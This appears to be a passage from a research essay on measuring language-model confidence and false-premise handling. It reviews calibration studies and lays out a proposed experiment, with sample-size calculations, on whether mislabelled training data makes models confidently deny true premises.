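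This score depends heavily on the text before the answer. The researchers collected answers from five open models on four datasets, then scored each answer after different prompts. The average score was 0.15 when the prompt contained only the question, and 0.73 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the question-only prompt, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 combinations, changing the prompt also changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. A study that used one prompt before training and another afterwards could therefore find a large rise in confidence that the training did not cause.

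The third reading is agreement among samples. If a model gives the same answer in 8 of 10 attempts, its confidence is 80%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares this with two other readings on 50 very hard science questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated most strongly with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to keep. With so few questions, neither difference is reliable. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model stated a usable confidence level on only 3, so a study has to decide in advance how to treat missing values.

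Ordinary fine-tuning can push these readings in opposite directions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and mathematics. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, fine-tuning made the score worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 and better in 104. Scores based on token probability tended to become overconfident, and those based on agreement underconfident. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. Afterwards it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

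None of that training involved false premises. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, also found that calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning in various open models. A rise in token confidence after training on FalseQA would therefore be weak evidence that false premises or wrong labels had caused it. Separating their effects from those of training in general requires comparing models that had the same amount and type of training on different data.

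None of the three readings measures how confident an answer sounds to the user. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 stand in for a user and rate how confident other models' answers sounded from their wording, then checked and adjusted its ratings by hand. For 5 of 11 models, answers rated 4 for confidence were less accurate than answers rated 2. The ratings matched accuracy considerably less well than did the confidence the models stated when asked. The models are old, but the method would suit the experiment, because the warning about Syn-(QA)2 concerns the claims that users read.

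### Certain errors about known facts

Simhi and colleagues used two harmless preambles to provoke confident errors on questions the models could otherwise answer correctly. One preamble was written in a child's voice, and the other was about two students taking a test.

Researchers have measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers all mean the same thing. They found confident errors with all three measures.

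Instruction-tuned models were more certain of their wrong answers than the original models were. In one test, about 20% of the original Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of its instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

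Many of the high-certainty errors recurred across preambles. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the high-certainty errors that occurred with either preamble occurred with both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. These errors were also hard to filter out. Of the three filters Simhi and colleagues tried, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers let the most errors through. Agreement among samples alone would therefore be a poor way for an experiment to tell errors from right answers.

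In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models knew the facts they had been classed as knowing by adjusting the models' internal states towards correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors about those facts, but less than 8% of the errors about facts classed as unknown. The distinction matters for false-premise training, which could make a model confidently deny a true premise either by replacing a fact it knew or by teaching it to deny a premise it still knows to be true. Asking the model about the fact directly, before and after training, would show which had happened.

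### Confidence in an answer and in a premise

A model can be confident in its answer to a question with a false premise. Wagner tested five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 false-premise and 500 ordinary questions from CREPE. Low confidence was a poor indicator of a false premise, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5.

On answerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, the same kind of confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. It also worked for questions about invented countries (0.90 for the one model tested), because the model was less confident about names it recognised as fictional. Most false premises contain only real names and familiar words, so they lack the cue that lowered the model's confidence.

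Asking the models to assess themselves helped only a little. When Wagner asked whether they could answer the question correctly, AUROC was 0.54 to 0.66. When he asked whether the question was sound, AUROC was 0.67 at best, and one model did worse than guessing because it rated nearly every question as sound. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better, at 0.69 to 0.78. The models were small, and larger ones may assess themselves better.

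An experiment on false premises therefore has to measure confidence in the premise separately. One way is to turn each premise into a yes-or-no question, such as "Are Imran Khan and Aamir Khan related?", and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The two are related, so a model that gives "no" 95% is confidently wrong about the premise, whatever it would have said in a full reply. The experiment still needs full replies, because models that approve most questions as a whole can reject most premises when shown them alone.

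An evaluation also needs to check whether the corrections in the replies are right. Wagner told two models to point out false assumptions and automatically compared their replies with CREPE's reference corrections. The comparison confirmed a correct objection for only 47% of the false-premise questions with one model and 61% with the other. Some of the failures were just unusually worded, but others were wrong corrections stated confidently, which a count of false denials alone would miss.

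### The missing experiment

The training data should come from facts that a checker can verify conclusively, such as lists of prize winners and medallists. Facts about people's relatives or schools are harder to verify, so the "clean" version of the data would contain an unknown number of errors. A set of 2,000 questions, half with true premises and half with false ones, would be about the size of FalseQA's training set.

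Before training, researchers would sort the facts into familiar and unfamiliar by asking the model about each one repeatedly, as Gekhman and colleagues did. They would then train copies of the same model on different training sets, with the same number of passes and settings.

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows the total change due to training |
| 2,000 true-premise questions | Shows the effect of fine-tuning without any denials |
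| Clean, familiar facts only | Shows the effect of practising denials the model has grounds for |
| Clean, unfamiliar facts only | Shows the effect of practising denials the model has no grounds for |
| Clean, half familiar and half unfamiliar | Baseline for the sets with errors |
| The same mixture with errors in 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the examples | Shows the effect of the errors |

Each kind of annotation error (a true premise marked false, a false premise marked true, and a wrong correction) needs its own training sets, because each should teach the model something different. Three kinds of error at four rates make 12 training sets with errors, each containing 20, 100, 200 or 500 wrong examples.

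To test the first kind of error, the researchers should remove 500 correct denials and add 500 questions whose replies wrongly deny a true premise, so that half of the replies are still denials. If they only relabelled 500 true premises as false, three quarters of the replies would be denials, and the model might deny more premises for that reason alone. For the second kind of error, they would replace correct ordinary answers with answers that accept a false premise. For the third, they would change only the text of the correction.

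Each wrong example also replaces a right one, and having fewer right examples could itself do harm. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* cites a finding that models can generalise even when wrong labels outnumber right ones, provided they have more data. A clean set of only 1,500 questions would show how much of the effect at 25% comes from having fewer right examples. Another set should put all the errors of the 5% version into a single subject, since real errors may cluster.

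The trained models would then take four tests.

1. Direct questions about the altered facts show whether a model has learned the particular falsehoods.
2. Paraphrases of those questions, including ones that reverse the order of the names, show whether it has learned more than a string of words. Tests of depth of belief, such as tasks that depend on the fact without stating it, could go further.
3. New true-premise and false-premise questions show whether it has picked up a habit of denying or accepting premises. Some should come from subjects and sources that the training data didn't include.
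4. Ordinary questions on unrelated facts show whether its errors have become more confident in general.

The first test has few questions at low error rates, because the 1% sets have only 20 altered facts. The researchers can collect more data by altering different facts in each training run. Every fact then has the right label in some runs and a wrong one in others, so they can compare the model's confidence about the same fact under both conditions.

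### How many questions and training runs

Suppose the model trained on clean data denies 5% of new true premises, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 8% after training on data with errors. The standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

questions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). Detecting a rise from 0.05 to 0.08 therefore takes about 1,060 true-premise questions per group.

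| Change in the rate | Questions per group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 5% to 8% | about 1,060 |
| 5% to 6% | about 8,200 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |

The last row matters for confident false denials, which are rarer than false denials overall. Even if training on wrong labels doubled their rate from 1% to 2%, a test with 1,060 questions would probably not detect the change. Existing test sets are too small to detect it. For example, Wang and colleagues had 300 true-premise test questions from Syn-(QA)2 and 100 from Cancer-Myth. Giving all the models the same questions and comparing their replies to each one would usually reduce the number of questions needed. Repeating questions would not make up for having too few different ones.

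A large test can't make up for having only one training run. Two runs on the same data can give different models, because the order of the examples and other random choices differ. The number of runs needed to detect a change of 3 points depends on how much they vary:

runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs ÷ 3)²

With a standard deviation of 2 points, this gives about seven runs per training set, or about 126 for the 18 sets described above. That is feasible with a small model and 2,000 short examples. But when Hu and colleagues trained MACAW-11B on 256 pairs, its false-denial rate had a standard deviation of 13.6 points between runs. With that much variation, the experiment would need more than 300 runs per set, so a few trial runs should come first to estimate the standard deviation. Using the same random choices for the clean version and the version with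 errors would also reduce the variation.

If the researchers made twelve independent comparisons with the clean data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to 46%. They should therefore name one main comparison in advance, such as confident false denials on new questions after training with 5% of true premises marked false. A steady rise in the effect as training data errors increase from 1% to 25% would also be more convincing than a single high result.

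Researchers should also set the number of training passes in advance. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, a score's ability to rank outputs fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. With changes that large, researchers who chose the stopping point after seeing the results could pick one that showed the effect they wanted.

### Errors in the test questions

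Labeling errors in the test can distort the results by as much as the effect under study. If 3% of the questions marked true-premise actually have false premises, a perfect model would deny those premises and appear to have a false-denial rate of 3%. Getting better at spotting false premises would therefore raise a model's measured false-denial rate.

Current test sets may well mislabel some questions. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that four of their models all disagreed with the published label on whether a model should decline to answer for 18.4% of 570 questions from (QA)2 and 6.9% of 1,373 from FalseQA. These disagreements show which questions someone should check by hand first, but the percentages are not the rates of labeling errors, because the four models had similar training and could all have missed the same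 false premises.

Two people should independently check each test premise against sources, without seeing any model's replies. Checking only the questions where a model's answer was marked wrong would miss incorrect labels that match the model's mistakes.

### Testing the automated judge

Each model will produce thousands of replies, so a language model will have to do most of the grading. Wang and colleagues used the alternative annotator test to compare their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with three graduate students, who each graded 150 replies from (QA)2, Syn-(QA)2 and CREPE.

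1. Set one student aside and average the other two students' scores for each reply.
2. Count how often the judge comes at least as close to that average as the student does, and how often the student comes at least as close as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance of 0.15 from the student's rate, because an automated judge is much cheaper, and test whether the judge's rate is still significantly higher than the result.
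4. Repeat this for every student. The judge passes if it beats more than half of them.

The judge beat all three students on both kinds of question. On true-premise questions, the judge was at least as close on 89% to 93% of replies, and the students on 84% to 89%. On false-premise questions, the judge's rates were 86% to 92%, while two students had rates of 83% and the third only 40%. The third student therefore graded very differently from the others, which made the comparison with that student easy to win and also affected the averages used in the other two comparisons.

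The test didn't include Cancer-Myth because grading those replies takes medical knowledge. So the result for the model that denied every true premise about cancer comes from a judge that nobody had validated on that dataset.

The judge also relied on the dataset's labels. Its instructions said that questions labelled true-premise contained no false presuppositions, and supplied the false claim for questions labelled false-premise. If a label was wrong, the judge would penalise a correct reply. Validating the judge doesn't fix this unless the human graders also check the labels.

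In the proposed experiment, human graders should score a sample of replies from the models trained on each training set, without knowing which model wrote which reply. A judge that is accurate on average could still be too lenient towards one style of reply, and the models trained on denials will write in a different style from the others.

### Checking for shortcuts

Every subject in the training data needs both true and false premises, in similar wording, to prevent a topic shortcut like the one in Cancer-Myth. The researchers can check for such shortcuts with a word-only classifier like Wagner's. If it predicts the labels much better than chance, a language model can too, and they should rewrite the questions before training.

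The same writers should produce both the right corrections and the inserted wrong ones, at similar lengths and with equally firm wording. If a language model writes the wrong corrections and people write the right ones, the trained model could learn to associate falsehoods with one style of writing. It might then repeat them only when a question resembles that style, and the test would underestimate the harm.

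### What would confirm or refute the worry

The warning about Syn-(QA)2 would be right in a narrow sense if models trained on particular falsehoods repeated them with at least 90% confidence more often than models trained on correct labels for the same facts. It would be right in a broader sense if confident errors on new questions also became more common as the error rate in the training data rose. In both cases, the increase should appear in most training runs and on more than one measure of confidence.

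Other results would point to a different cause.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Confidence rises equally in all trained models, including the one trained on true premises only | Fine-tuning in general |
| Clean and mislabelled data produce equally many confident false denials, and true-premise data does not | Practice at denying premises |
| Only clean data about unfamiliar facts produces them | Denials the model has no grounds for |
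| Wrong labels produce more errors, but at low confidence | Worse accuracy without more confidence |
| Harm appears only with 25% errors | An effect that matters little for datasets with error rates of a few percent |

To refute the worry, researchers would have to choose the largest increase in the false-denial rate that they consider harmless, for example one percentage point, and show that the true increase is very probably smaller. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment could miss a real effect. If the false-denial rate is near 5%, measuring the difference to within one point either way takes about 3,650 questions per group, as well as enough training runs. The results on the altered facts would have to pass a similar test, because a model could treat new questions normally and still repeat a falsehood it had learned from a wrong label.
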